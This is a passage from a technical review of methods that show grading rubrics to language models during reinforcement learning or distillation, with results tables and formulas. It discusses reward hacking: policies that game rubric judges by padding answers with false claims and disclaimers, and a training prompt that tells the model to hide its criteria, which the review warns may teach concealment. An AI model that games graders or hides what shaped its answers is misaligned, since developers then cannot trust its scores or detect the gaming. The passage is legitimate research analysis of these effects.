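Mahmoud and colleagues turned the effect of reading the rubric into a way to monitor training. They call it the self-internalization gap, and it needs no judge. It measures how close the policy has come to writing, without the rubric, the answers it would write with it. At each checkpoint the calculation goes like this:

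1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. For each answer, look up the probability that the policy gave to every word, take the logarithms and average them. Call this average $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
3. Take the rubric out of the prompt and work out the same average for the same words. Call it $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Subtract, and average over all 3,000 answers.

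$$\Delta^{(t)}=\frac{1}{|D|\,K}\sum_{i,j}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}}\big(o^{(t)}_{i,j}\big)-\ell^{\text{cond}}\big(o^{(t)}_{i,j}\big)\right]$$

Here $o^{(t)}_{i,j}$ is the $j$-th answer to question $i$ at checkpoint $t$, $|D| = 300$ is the number of questions, and $K = 10$ is the number of answers to each question. The "words" are actually tokens, which can be whole words or pieces of words.

Suppose the policy has the fever rubric in its prompt and writes an answer that opens by asking the child's age. The answer's average log-probability per word is −0.5 with the rubric and −0.8 without it, a gap of −0.3. Each word was therefore, on average, about 1.35 times as likely with the rubric ($e^{0.3}\approx1.35$). If training teaches the policy to ask the age without the rubric, the −0.8 rises towards −0.5 and the gap shrinks towards zero.

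Within each of the four training runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97. The turning points are better evidence, because any two quantities that mostly rise during training will correlate. In the runs with the weak judge, the gap was smallest in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, while the training judge's reward was still rising. With the two larger policies, the gap was again smallest at or near the best checkpoint. A developer who stopped training there would have lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for one who relied on the training judge.

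Longer answers don't explain the result. In medicine, answer length grew about fourfold under the weak judge and nearly threefold under the strong one, but the gap kept closing only under the strong judge.

The measure assumes that the rubric-guided answers are good ones to aim for. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two weak-judge runs, where the panel's score for rubric-guided answers stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. But the panel was marking against the same rubric that the policy had just read. The check shows that the target answers satisfy the rubric throughout training, but it doesn't show whether they are good in other respects.

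A closing gap is a sign that the policy has absorbed the rubric, but a developer can't read it as a sign of better answers. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint, yet the resulting policy's answers usually lost to the untrained model's when the judges had no rubric. Either the rubric-guided answers share the faults that those judges disliked, or the policy picked up faults that the gap doesn't measure.

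### Telling the model not to mention the rubric

Some prompts word the request not to mention the rubric more strongly than others. Rezaei and colleagues introduce the list as "hidden evaluation criteria" and end with "Address the criteria naturally without explicitly referencing them." Zhou and colleagues use stronger wording. They sort the criteria into points to include and points to avoid, ask for a response that appears "natural and spontaneous", and add, "Revealing that you have access to evaluation criteria would be considered cheating".

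An instruction like this is useful because answers are worse when they refer to a list the reader can't see. A parent with a feverish child, for example, doesn't need to know which criterion the answer is addressing. A policy that learned to mention the criteria would also do so in conversations where no list exists.

Still, the wording matters if training then reinforces the answers, as in Zhou and colleagues' method. Their prompt allows the model to use the criteria but treats revealing them as an offence. A model rewarded under this prompt practises shaping an answer around a grader's list while making the answer look unprompted. That might carry over into concealment elsewhere, but no published experiment has compared training with and without the instruction. A milder prompt could ask the model to write for the reader and leave the list out of the answer, without mentioning cheating.

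The instruction also makes gaming harder to find. Any reader can spot gaming in an answer that includes a claim to meet the rubric, like the physics answer that got full marks without a derivation. A policy that follows the instruction will leave out the claim and keep the sentence about the dose depending on weight. In the experiments by Rezaei and colleagues, the model named the criteria in most of its reasoning traces even though the prompt asked it not to refer to them. Developers who can read a model's reasoning have a better chance of catching gaming there than in the text that reaches the user.

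## Reinforcement learning with the rubric in the prompt

Putting the rubric in a model's prompt raises the model's score immediately, but only while the rubric is there. Some developers therefore include the rubric during training, hoping that the model will keep writing better answers without it. The results range from clear gains to clear losses.

### The case for showing the criteria

Suppose one in a hundred of the policy's answers includes a question about the feverish child's age. The chance that at least one answer in a group of eight includes it is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, training does not encourage the question.

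*RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a HealthBench example in which all eight of the untrained policy's answers missed a criterion that asked for a medical disclaimer and advice to see an obstetrician before travelling. After 300 steps of training against the hidden rubric, five of eight answers still missed it.

A rubric in the prompt can supply the missing examples of answers that meet a criterion, but it can also supply too many. If the rubric leads the policy to ask the child's age in nine answers out of ten, all eight answers will ask in about 43% of groups (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The policy learns as little about that criterion from those groups as from groups in which no answer asks, because the answers don't differ on it. Training needs a mixture, so the more elaborate methods vary how much of the rubric they show for each answer.

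### Scoring rules that stay in the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tried the simplest version, which they call MeRF (motivation-enhanced reinforcement finetuning). They trained six open models on puzzles where the solver must work out which characters are knights, who always tell the truth, and which are knaves, who always lie. They trained each model once with an ordinary prompt and once with the scoring rules added. Besides the points for correctness, a response gained 1 point for following the required layout and lost 1 for ignoring it.

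A policy can get stuck under this scoring. A correct, well-formatted answer earns 3 points, a wrong but well-formatted one loses 0.5, and an unreadable one in the wrong layout loses 3. A policy that never solves a puzzle can raise its reward from −3 to −0.5 by fixing its layout, but after that it has no further reward differences to learn from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of their hidden-rule runs got stuck this way.

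The training set had 4,500 puzzles with three to seven characters. The test set had 700 new ones with two to eight characters, and the test prompts left out the scoring rules. The table gives the share of test puzzles each model solved.

| Model | Untrained | Trained with rules hidden | Trained with rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.63 |
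| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.86 |

All six models did better after training with the rules, but the gain was smaller on mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Base solved 36.8% on the first attempt, averaged over four test sets, compared with 33.4% for the version trained without the rules. Two of those sets have only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score on either set by more than 3 points.

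Most of the benefit came from training. Adding the rules to the prompt didn't help the untrained model. Adding them at test time raised the score of the policy trained without them by 4% and that of the policy trained with them by 2%. Medical rubrics, by contrast, raised untrained models' scores by 45 points. The puzzle rules contain no part of any solution, so a model can't copy answers from them.

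The rules seem to have helped the policy find correct solutions to learn from. Zhang and colleagues tracked pass@k, the share of puzzles that a policy solves at least once in k attempts. The policy trained with the rules had a higher pass@4 and pass@8 at step 140 than the policy trained without them had at step 280, the end of training. Each training group had eight answers, so pass@8 roughly measures how often a group contains a correct solution. The policy trained without the rules hardly improved on either measure after step 140. Its word choices also became less varied sooner, which gave it fewer chances to find better answers.

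Two further runs used inaccurate rules. One prompt described the points for correctness but not those for layout. The policy trained with it did better than the one trained without rules but worse than the one given the full list. The other prompt reversed every score, so that wrong answers appeared to earn the most. The policy trained with that prompt learned erratically at first, then recovered and ended up doing better than the policies trained without rules and with incomplete rules.

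Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy learned either to ignore the reversed scores or to read them backwards. In either case, its behaviour followed the reward when the prompt and the reward disagreed. A developer therefore can't count on well-meant rules in a prompt to stop a policy from exploiting a judge that rewards something else. The puzzles can't test this directly, because they are graded by a program that compares the final answer with the known solution, which leaves little to exploit.

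### Showing the rubric, then withdrawing it

RuscaRL, the scaffolding method that Zhou and colleagues developed for open-ended questions, sets the share of criteria in each prompt by the answer's place in its group and by the stage of training. The share for answer $i$ is

$$\lambda_i(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\alpha(t-t_0)}}\times\frac{G-i}{G-1}$$

Here $G$ is the number of answers in the group and $t$ is the fraction of training completed. The right-hand factor falls in equal steps from 1 for the first answer to 0 for the last. The left-hand factor is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that starts near 1 and ends near 0. $t_0$ sets when it reaches one half, and $\alpha$ sets how steeply it falls.

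With the usual settings, $\alpha=125$ and $t_0=0.2$, the left-hand factor stays above 0.99 for the first 16% of training and is below 0.01 after 24%. The medical run made five passes through 4,500 questions in batches of 64, or about 350 steps in all, so the rubric was phased out between roughly steps 56 and 84, around the end of the first pass. The policy therefore answered most questions once with criteria in the prompt and about four more times without them.

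At each step the method works like this:

1. Multiply each answer's share by the number of criteria and round to a whole number.
2. Draw that many criteria at random and add them to the question.
3. Have the policy write the eight answers.
4. Have the judge mark every answer against the whole rubric, including the criteria that the answer's prompt left out.
5. Compute the advantages and update the policy.

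Take the fever question at the start of training. Suppose that, left alone, the policy names the danger signs and recommends aspirin, and that it also does whatever the criteria in its prompt ask. One group might look like this:

| Answer | Share of rubric | Criteria in the prompt | Points | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | All four | 12 | 1.00 | +1.69 |
| 2 | 86% | Age, danger signs, no aspirin | 9 | 0.75 | +0.91 |
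| 3 | 71% | Danger signs, weight, no aspirin | 7 | 0.58 | +0.39 |
| 4 | 57% | Age, weight | 7 | 0.58 | +0.39 |
| 5 | 43% | Danger signs, weight | 2 | 0.17 | −0.91 |
| 6 | 29% | No aspirin | 4 | 0.33 | −0.39 |
| 7 | 14% | Age | 4 | 0.33 | −0.39 |
| 8 | 0% | None | −1 | −0.08 | −1.69 |

If none of the eight prompts contained criteria, all the answers would resemble the eighth, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing. The same would happen if all eight prompts contained the full rubric and every answer scored 12. Halfway through the withdrawal, the eight prompts would contain 2, 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0 criteria.

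### Probabilities without the list

In the last step's update, GRPO multiplies each word's advantage by the ratio of the word's probability under the policy being updated to its probability under the policy that wrote the answer. The software can compute either probability with or without the criteria in the prompt. Zhou and colleagues compute both without the criteria, so the software treats each answer as if the policy had written it from the question alone.

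Leaving the criteria out of both probabilities is wrong by the usual theory, because the policy had them when it wrote the answer. The correct ratio would include them in the denominator. Suppose the policy starts its answer by asking the child's age with probability 0.5 when it can see the criterion and 0.01 when it can't. The correct ratio then begins at 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, which shrinks the update to a fiftieth of its normal size. The policy therefore learns little from the words it would rarely write unaided, which are the words the method is meant to teach. Without the criteria in either probability, the ratio begins at 1. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, since the correct ratio varies much more from word to word.

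They tested all three versions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HealthBench. Leaving the criteria out of both probabilities scored 56.4, the theoretically correct ratio scored 44.8, and including the criteria in both scored 45.7. Ordinary training with a hidden rubric scored 52.0, so the last two versions did worse than not showing the policy the rubric at all.

### Scores with the rubric hidden, always shown, and withdrawn

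Zhou and colleagues compared three kinds of training on the same data. To train the policy that always saw the rubric, they followed the MeRF recipe and put every criterion in every prompt throughout training. HealthBench normally gives a model only the conversation, so this policy must answer without the criteria it saw in training. The scores below are for 500 HealthBench questions held out of training and for tests of writing and instruction-following.

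| Model | Test | Untrained | Rubric hidden | Rubric always shown | Shown, then withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | HealthBench | 23.4 | 52.0 | 36.8 | 56.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | WritingBench | 45.2 | 53.7 | 45.9 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 71.0 | 75.1 | 71.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HealthBench | 8.5 | 42.0 | 21.7 | 46.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | WritingBench | 23.8 | 40.1 | 43.4 | 46.0 |
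| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | 32.0 | 53.4 | 52.3 | 56.2 |

On HealthBench, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 15 points lower when the rubric was always shown than when it was hidden, but 4.4 points higher when the rubric was shown and then withdrawn. The gains from showing and then withdrawing it were mostly smaller on other medical tests. Newer models gained more on HealthBench: a 4-billion-parameter model scored 56.5 against 49.6, and a 30-billion-parameter model scored 61.1 against 53.3.

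Part of the gain may reflect tuning, because Zhou and colleagues compared schedule settings on HealthBench, the same benchmark they use for the headline result, and chose different values of $t_0$ for different models. The choice of judge mattered more than showing the rubric. When they replaced the training judge with a lighter one that agreed with human experts almost as often, the scaffolded policy's score fell from 56.4 to 48.9.

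Their ablations, experiments that change one part of the method at a time, support both kinds of variation:

- **Within the group.** Graded shares beat giving the full rubric to all eight answers, and they beat giving it to none.
- **Over time.** The sigmoid beat a steady decline and several curved ones. Keeping the rubric at full strength throughout did much worse.
- **Speed and timing.** Withdrawing the rubric too early, too late, too abruptly or too slowly lowered the score, but most settings still beat hidden-rubric training.

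Showing the policy the rubric helped less when it had already been trained on good examples. When Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to imitate answers by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, the scaffolded version scored 56.9 on HealthBench and the hidden-rubric version 55.5. With Qwen2.5-7B, the hidden-rubric version scored higher, 36.5 to 35.4. This fits the idea that the rubric helps mainly by getting good answers into the training groups, which imitation also does.

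### Why constant display might help on puzzles and hurt on medicine

The most likely reason for the opposite results is what the two lists contain. The puzzle rules are generic, so the policy still has to solve the puzzle. The medical criteria are specific to each prompt and often include the fact that earns the points. A policy that always sees them can score well by restating them in prose, so training strengthens that skill instead of medical knowledge. The policy then loses most of its score when the criteria are removed.

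This is an inference, because the two studies used different tasks, models and scoring methods, and no one has varied the type of criteria alone. Some of the evidence also fits poorly. Qwen2.5-7B did better on WritingBench when it always saw the rubric than when it never did, even though the writing rubrics were specific to each question. Writing criteria may be harder to copy than medical facts, but the instruction-tuned version of the same model showed no such benefit.

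Dependence on the list may not be the only cause. Keeping the rubric at full strength did badly in the ablation of RuscaRL's schedule, even though RuscaRL leaves the criteria out of the probabilities, so its updates don't directly reward using a list. One possible reason is that a policy that nearly always has help gets little practice at answering from the question alone, so training has few chances to correct its mistakes there. Another is that if the criteria already lift every answer in a group close to full marks, the remaining differences may be mostly noise in the judge's marking.

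A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. It would train four copies of one model on the same questions with the same judge, using either generic or prompt-specific criteria and either hiding them or always showing them. It would then test each copy with and without its criteria. If the policy depends on reading the criteria, the copy that always saw prompt-specific ones should score high with them and low without them, while the copy that always saw generic ones should score about the same either way. The self-internalization gap that Mahmoud and colleagues devised should also stay wide, which would reveal the dependence during training.

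A better test would put a factual error in the rubric, because in a hospital, whether a policy copies such an error would matter far more than its rubric score. For example, if a criterion lists 15 mEq of sodium bicarbonate instead of the correct 150, a policy that has learned to copy will write 15, while one that has learned the medicine should flag the error or give the right dose.

### Later attempts to repeat and refine the method

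Three later studies trained models with RuscaRL to compare it with their own methods. Hou and colleagues tested it on eight benchmarks in writing, conversation, health and science, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used seven benchmarks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation*, used four science benchmarks. The table gives the average score from each study.

| Model and tests | Untrained | Rubric hidden | Shown, then withdrawn |
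|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, eight tests | 47.2 | 56.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, eight tests | 57.1 | 67.2 | 58.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, seven tests | 39.2 | 45.6 | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, seven tests | 44.0 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, four science tests | 59.9 | 63.4 | 61.4 |

The original advantage didn't reappear in any of these averages. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, which could account for small gaps. This explains the eight-point gap that Hou and colleagues found less well, because both their team and RuscaRL's included researchers at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto. Hou and colleagues attribute the loss to a collapse when the rubric disappears, from which later training doesn't fully recover.

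The number of passes through the data may also matter. Zhou and colleagues returned to each medical question about four times after withdrawing its criteria. In their repeat of the study, Hou and colleagues trained for 500 steps of 64 questions on nearly 30,000 health questions, so their policy saw most questions only once. By the time the rubric faded, around step 100, it had seen criteria for about a fifth of them. Zhou's policy could therefore practise recalling each rubric's criteria, while Hou's mostly could not. No one has tested this explanation.

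Hou and colleagues designed their own method, RISE-RL, to show the policy less of the rubric. For each question, the policy first writes eight answers without seeing any criteria. The software then sets each criterion's priority by multiplying its weight by the number of answers that missed it. If all eight answers to the fever question fail to ask the child's age, that criterion gets a priority of 40. If six of them leave out the dose by weight, that one gets 18. The five criteria with the highest priority go into the prompt, and the policy writes eight more answers. The software keeps only the guided answers that score above the unaided average on the whole rubric. It trains on these separately from the unaided answers, with more emphasis on words the policy would be unlikely to write from the question alone. The extra prompts stopped after 80 steps in the larger model's writing run and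 after 60 in its health run.

This beat hidden-rubric training by an average of 1.3 points for the four-billion-parameter model and 3.3 for the larger one. Showing five missed criteria worked better than showing one, ten or all of them. When Hou and colleagues kept the guidance on throughout, the larger model's scores levelled off or fell late in training. They trained each method once per subject and evaluated each run three times.

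Huang and colleagues replaced the fixed schedule with guidance that depends on the policy's current weaknesses. They sorted the criteria from many science questions into six broad capabilities, such as deriving quantities, explaining mechanisms and weighing evidence. Before each update, the policy answers every question four times without help, and the software identifies its weakest capability. If its score on that capability is low and few or none of the answers succeed, four of the next eight answers get guidance on that capability. Otherwise the policy writes all eight unaided.

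The guidance is also gentler than a list in the prompt. At each word, the software compares the policy's probabilities under two prompts, one describing the weak capability and one containing only neutral advice, and shifts the unaided policy slightly towards words that the capability prompt makes more likely. The neutral prompt is meant to cancel out the effect of having more instructions.

The resulting policy beat hidden-rubric training by 2.6, 1.8, 2.4 and 0.1 points on four tests. Removing the guidance lowered its score on 128 development questions from 55.4 to 48.4, but ordinary hidden-rubric training scored 54.3 on the same questions. The seven-point drop therefore mostly reflects how much the other parts of the method rely on the guidance. The 1.1-point advantage over ordinary training is a better estimate of what the whole method adds.

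### Scores are not a measure of gaming

These studies all aimed to raise scores, and none of the methods' developers tested for gaming with readers who hadn't seen the rubric. Zhou and colleagues trained with one judge and tested with another, GPT-4.1. A second judge can catch marking errors, but not faults that the criteria leave out. They discuss gaming only through illustrations, such as a request for a restaurant review that uses the word "delicious" at least five times, where the bad answer repeats the word over and over. They argue that a judge with a rubric would be less easily fooled than a keyword counter. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the only direct check on a scaffolded policy, which lost almost as much appropriateness as the ordinary policy.

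One ablation by Zhou and colleagues comes close to testing whether seeing a rubric helps a policy exploit a faulty reward. They damaged their training rubrics in five ways, such as deleting half the criteria or reversing the sign of every score, and then tested the policies on the intact HealthBench rubrics. If seeing the rubric did help, the scaffolded policy should have scored lower than the hidden-rubric one. It scored higher in all five cases, by 2.5 to 6.1 points. With half the criteria deleted, the scaffolded policy scored 48.1 and the hidden-rubric policy 43.2. With the signs reversed, they scored 8.2 and 4.3, both far below the untrained model's 23.4. The evidence is limited because the intact rubrics also have omissions, and a policy that exploited those would not lose points on this test.

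Tests with fixed answers are harder to game by padding, and RISE-RL, the selective method, improved accuracy on two of them. With the 14-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 56.0% under hidden-rubric training to 59.6%. On the medical exam questions in MedQA, accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.6%. GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so the first gain amounts to about seven more correct answers.

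Zhou and colleagues count it as a success that their trained policy wrote answers the original model could hardly have produced. In the most extreme case, each word was on average 2.6 million times as likely after training as before. The original model must therefore have given the words an average probability below one in 2.6 million, which is far too low for ordinary prose. The answer scored 0.54 higher than the original model's. The score can't show whether it was a real discovery or odd text that the judge happened to rate highly, so the answers themselves need a closer look.

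The obstetric example has a similar problem. RISE-RL cut the number of answers that missed the combined disclaimer and consultation criterion from eight out of eight to none. A pregnant traveller may well benefit from advice to see an obstetrician. But Mahmoud and colleagues' policies added disclaimers, among other things, as judges without the rubric came to prefer the untrained model. A method that targets whatever the policy keeps omitting will also teach it to add disclaimers faster.

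## Showing the rubric only to a teacher model

Policies that see the rubric during training can come to depend on it, and removing it doesn't reliably help. Several research teams have instead shown the rubric only to a second model, called the teacher, and not to the policy, called the student. The student therefore can't become dependent on seeing the rubric. In the simplest version, training also uses no judge, so the student can't learn to fool one. However, the rubric and its flaws still influence what the student writes.

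### Privileged information before language models

In 2009 Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist proposed that a learning program could benefit from information available only during training, which they called privileged information. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, give the example of a program that predicts, before an operation, how the patient will be doing three weeks later. Ordinary training data consist of pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, where $x_i$ is what the doctors knew beforehand and $y_i$ is the outcome. Hospital records also contain $x_i^*$, the complications during surgery and the symptoms that followed. The program can train on this information from past patients, but won't have it when making a prediction for a new patient.

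The extra records help the program decide how much to trust each case. A patient who looked healthy may have done badly because of an accident in the operating theatre, so the program can learn little from that case about the warning signs before surgery. Vapnik and Izmailov calculate the most that such hints could help. If a teacher could say exactly how far the best possible rule misses each training example, the bound on the student's avoidable error would shrink in proportion to the number of examples, instead of its square root. About 320 examples would then be as useful as 100,000 without that information. Real teachers don't know those numbers, and their explanations only approximate them.

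*Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning* (2017) applied the same idea to robots that learn in simulation. One network, the actor, chooses the robot's moves, and another, the critic, estimates how well each move will turn out. The critic received the exact state of the simulated world, while the actor received only camera images. The critic learned faster from exact data and so gave the actor better guidance, and the finished robot needed only the actor.

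*Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) later pointed out that each camera image in those tests gave an unobstructed view of nearly the whole workspace. The actor could therefore see, in another form, almost everything the critic knew. Tests like these don't show what happens when the teacher knows something the student can't find out.

Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of distillation for mathematical reasoning, take a rule from the robotics work. Under this rule, privileged information helps if the student can reconstruct it from what it will have at test time, and harms if it can't. In a driving experiment they cite, one program knew the exact layout of the road, and a second learned to imitate the first using a camera. That worked because the layout was visible in the images. If the first program instead braked for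 a pedestrian hidden behind a van, the second would see only the van, and could at best learn to brake behind vans some of the time.

### What carries over to rubrics

A judge with a hidden rubric resembles the robot's critic because it scores the policy using information the policy doesn't have. A teacher uses the same information to guide every word. *Unifying distillation and privileged information* (2015), by Vapnik, David Lopez-Paz and two others, had already treated learning from a teacher's probabilities and learning from its explanations as two cases of one scheme.

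The reconstruction rule separates criteria that look alike in a rubric. A student that knows some medicine can work out from a parent's message that the child's age matters, but not that the rubric requires at least four symptoms in separate bullet points. From criteria like the second, it can learn only a general habit, such as writing more bullet points whenever a question sounds medical.

Robert and Qader put rubrics towards the safer end of their ranking of privileged information. A list of qualities leaves many good answers open. They consider a final answer the riskiest, because a teacher that knows it no longer hesitates. In one experiment they describe, models that reason before answering got up to 17% worse in relative terms after learning from a teacher that had read the full worked solution, partly because they stopped writing words like "wait" and "maybe", which help a model to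 reconsider. Models whose teacher had read only the final answer stayed about as good as before, which fits the ranking less well. Robert and Qader say that the evidence only partly supports their ranking, and it comes from mathematics. A medical criterion such as "beriberi" or "about 150 mEq" is closer to a final answer than to a list of qualities.

Vapnik's theory also assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the teacher. The notes don't affect whether the surgical patient recovers, so a misleading note shows up as a wrong prediction. With rubrics, the privileged information and the mark usually come from the same list. If the fever rubric omits overdoses of other medicines, the teacher isn't prompted to avoid them and the test can't penalise them. Faster learning then means learning the rubric faster, which is useful only to the extent that the rubric is good.

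### A frozen copy as the teacher

Rezaei and colleagues published the simplest version for rubrics in June 2026, under the name rubric-guided self-distillation. Their teacher is a frozen copy of the untrained student, so it knows no more medicine than the student does. Its only advantage is the rubric in its prompt, which was enough to raise the same models' scores by about 45 points on medical questions. One training step goes like this:

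1. The student reads the question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher reads the question, the rubric and the student's answer. It writes nothing. At each position it calculates how likely each possible next word is, given the words the student had written up to there.
3. The software makes the same calculation for the student, without the rubric.
4. It adjusts the student so that its probabilities move towards the teacher's.

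The quantity that training reduces is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid q,\,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid q,R,\,y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

Here $q$ is the question, $R$ the rubric, $T$ the length of the answer in tokens, and $y_{<t}$ the part of the answer before position $t$. $\pi_S$ and $\pi_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token. $D$ is a clipped Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much these probabilities differ. It is zero when they are identical, and the clipping keeps a few large differences from dominating.

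Suppose the student's answer to the fever question begins "Keep your child cool". The chance of opening with a question about the child's age is 1% for the student, which doesn't see the rubric, and 50% for the teacher, which does. The software compares the two models' probabilities, including for words the student didn't choose, so training on this answer makes the question about age more likely even though the answer doesn't contain it. Under GRPO, the student would first have to ask the question by chance and score well for it.

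*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) lists three weaknesses in the teacher's guidance: the teacher may use shortcuts that don't work without the privileged information, favour answers the student would almost never write, or guide badly once the student has made a mistake. For example, if the student has already written "Give your child aspirin", the teacher can only look for the best way to continue a bad sentence.

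### How the two kinds of training compare

Rezaei and colleagues compared self-distillation with ordinary GRPO, which used GPT-4o-mini as its judge. They trained four models on the RubricHub questions in medicine and science, and GPT-5.4 scored the results. In self-distillation, the student wrote one answer per question in each of five passes through the data, compared with 16 for GRPO. GRPO needed about a million calls to the judge in medicine and 1.6 million in science, while self-distillation needed none.

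In medicine the average gain was 6.1 points for self-distillation and 5.9 for GRPO, and in science it was 4.9 and 4.5. These are ties because most configurations ran only once, and when the researchers repeated one three times, its peak score varied by about 0.4 points. Averaging the four models' gains separately for each test shows a difference between tests that the overall averages hide.

| Test | Who wrote the rubrics | Gain, GRPO | Gain, self-distillation |
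|---|---|---|---|
| RubricHub medicine | Machines, same collection as training | +7.1 | +8.8 |
| HealthBench | Physicians | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| RubricHub science | Machines, same collection as training | +2.9 | +3.5 |
| ResearchQA | A separate benchmark of research questions | +6.1 | +6.3 |

In medicine, the student whose teacher saw the rubric did better on rubrics like those it had trained on and worse on the physicians' rubrics. It may have learned more of the preferences specific to RubricHub. The pattern is weak, because the science results don't show the same reversal and one model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, accounts for more than half of the gap on HealthBench.

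With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, GRPO matched self-distillation on RubricHub medicine (36.7 vs. 36.8) and beat it in science (39.2 vs. 35.9). Self-distillation makes the most sense when a good judge is too expensive.

### Shorter answers with fewer false claims

Rezaei and colleagues report that on Qwen-2.5-7B, self-distillation reached its best score with answers about half as long as GRPO's. Their detailed results for the two Qwen-2.5 models show a slightly smaller gap at the best checkpoints, where GRPO's answers were 1.4 to 1.8 times as long as self-distillation's. By the end of training they were 1.6 to 2.3 times as long. The two models that reason before answering didn't follow this pattern, and in science their answers were longer after self-distillation than after GRPO.

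Length matters because longer answers under hidden-rubric training contained more errors. The researchers had GPT-5.4 identify every checkable medical claim in answers to 300 HealthBench questions, then judge each claim from its own knowledge.

| Qwen-2.5-7B, medicine | Claims per answer | False claims per answer | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.8 | 4.8 | 30.5% |
| After GRPO | 38.4 | 17.3 | 45.1% |
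| After self-distillation | 25.8 | 9.1 | 35.1% |

This is the best evidence so far that moving the rubric from a judge to a teacher reduces the harm. But GRPO used the weaker judge, and the audit doesn't cover training with the stronger one. Self-distillation also nearly doubled the number of false claims. It has no judge to exploit, so the false claims probably came from the teacher, which had a long list of points to cover and no more medical knowledge than the student. Rezaei and colleagues didn't audit the teacher's own answers, which would test this.

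### Reasoning that mentions a list the student can't see

When models that think before answering had the rubric in their prompt, most of their reasoning traces referred to it, often by criterion number. A student trained on those traces would start writing "that covers criterion 2" in conversations without a rubric.

Rezaei and colleagues therefore left the reasoning out of the loss and trained the student to match the teacher only on the final answer. The reasoning made up about 70% of the tokens. Leaving it out raised scores by 2 to 4 points, which suggests that copying the teacher's reasoning style had hurt the student.

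The mask removes the most obvious trace of the rubric, but words in the final answer that the teacher favours because they match a criterion still count fully in training. The mask also works only when a model marks its reasoning as separate from its answer. The same weights produce both, so training on the answers could still change the reasoning, and the study doesn't report what the students' reasoning looked like afterwards.

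### Why the student has to write the answers

Apple researchers tested a closely related method in *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*. Their teacher received one list of things the response should do and another of things it should not, without the criteria's weights. They trained on 2,000 HealthBench questions and tested on 2,500 others. Scores are fractions of the available points.

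| Model | Untrained | GRPO | Best result with a rubric-reading teacher | Best result with a teacher that read a model answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.169 | 0.193 | 0.215 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.269 | 0.268 | 0.347 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.141 | 0.116 | 0.213 | 0.134 |

The advantage over GRPO looks large mainly because GRPO gained so little, only 2.4 points on Qwen2.5-7B. Rezaei and colleagues' GRPO run on that model gained 9.4 points on HealthBench, with six times as many questions and twice as many answers to each. The comparison between kinds of teacher is more useful because those runs shared a training recipe.

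Training happens on the student's own answers, and there the rubric shifted the teacher's probabilities 1.7 times as much as a model answer did. A criterion such as "advise the patient to see a doctor" applies to almost any draft, while a model answer gives little guidance on what should come next in the student's text. A teacher shown a model answer assigns high probability to that answer's wording, and its probabilities differed from the student's almost nine times as much on the model answer as on the student's own text.

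The gain vanished when the student learned from text it hadn't written. In one variant, the teacher saw the rubric and wrote the answers, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities on them. Qwen2.5-7B then scored 0.154, slightly below the untrained model. In another, the model wrote answers with the rubric in its prompt, and supervised training then taught the student to reproduce them without the rubric. Qwen2.5-7B stayed at 0.169, Qwen2.5-14B fell from 0.269 to 0.226, and only the Llama model improved, to 0.176.

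So text that a model wrote while seeing the rubric is a poor substitute for a teacher that sees the rubric, at least as measured by scores. Work by Wang and colleagues suggests that such text may also cause gaming.

### Distillation first, then rewards

Wang and colleagues trained students in two stages. In the first, a much larger teacher model read the rubric and guided the student. They used a Qwen2.5 teacher with 32 billion parameters for students with 3 and 7 billion, and a Llama teacher with 70 billion for a student with 8 billion. In the second stage, the student trained without the teacher, using GRPO with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

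The second stage exists because students learning by imitation improved for a while and then levelled off well below their teacher. The training judge also scored distillation alone lower than GRPO alone on all three benchmarks.

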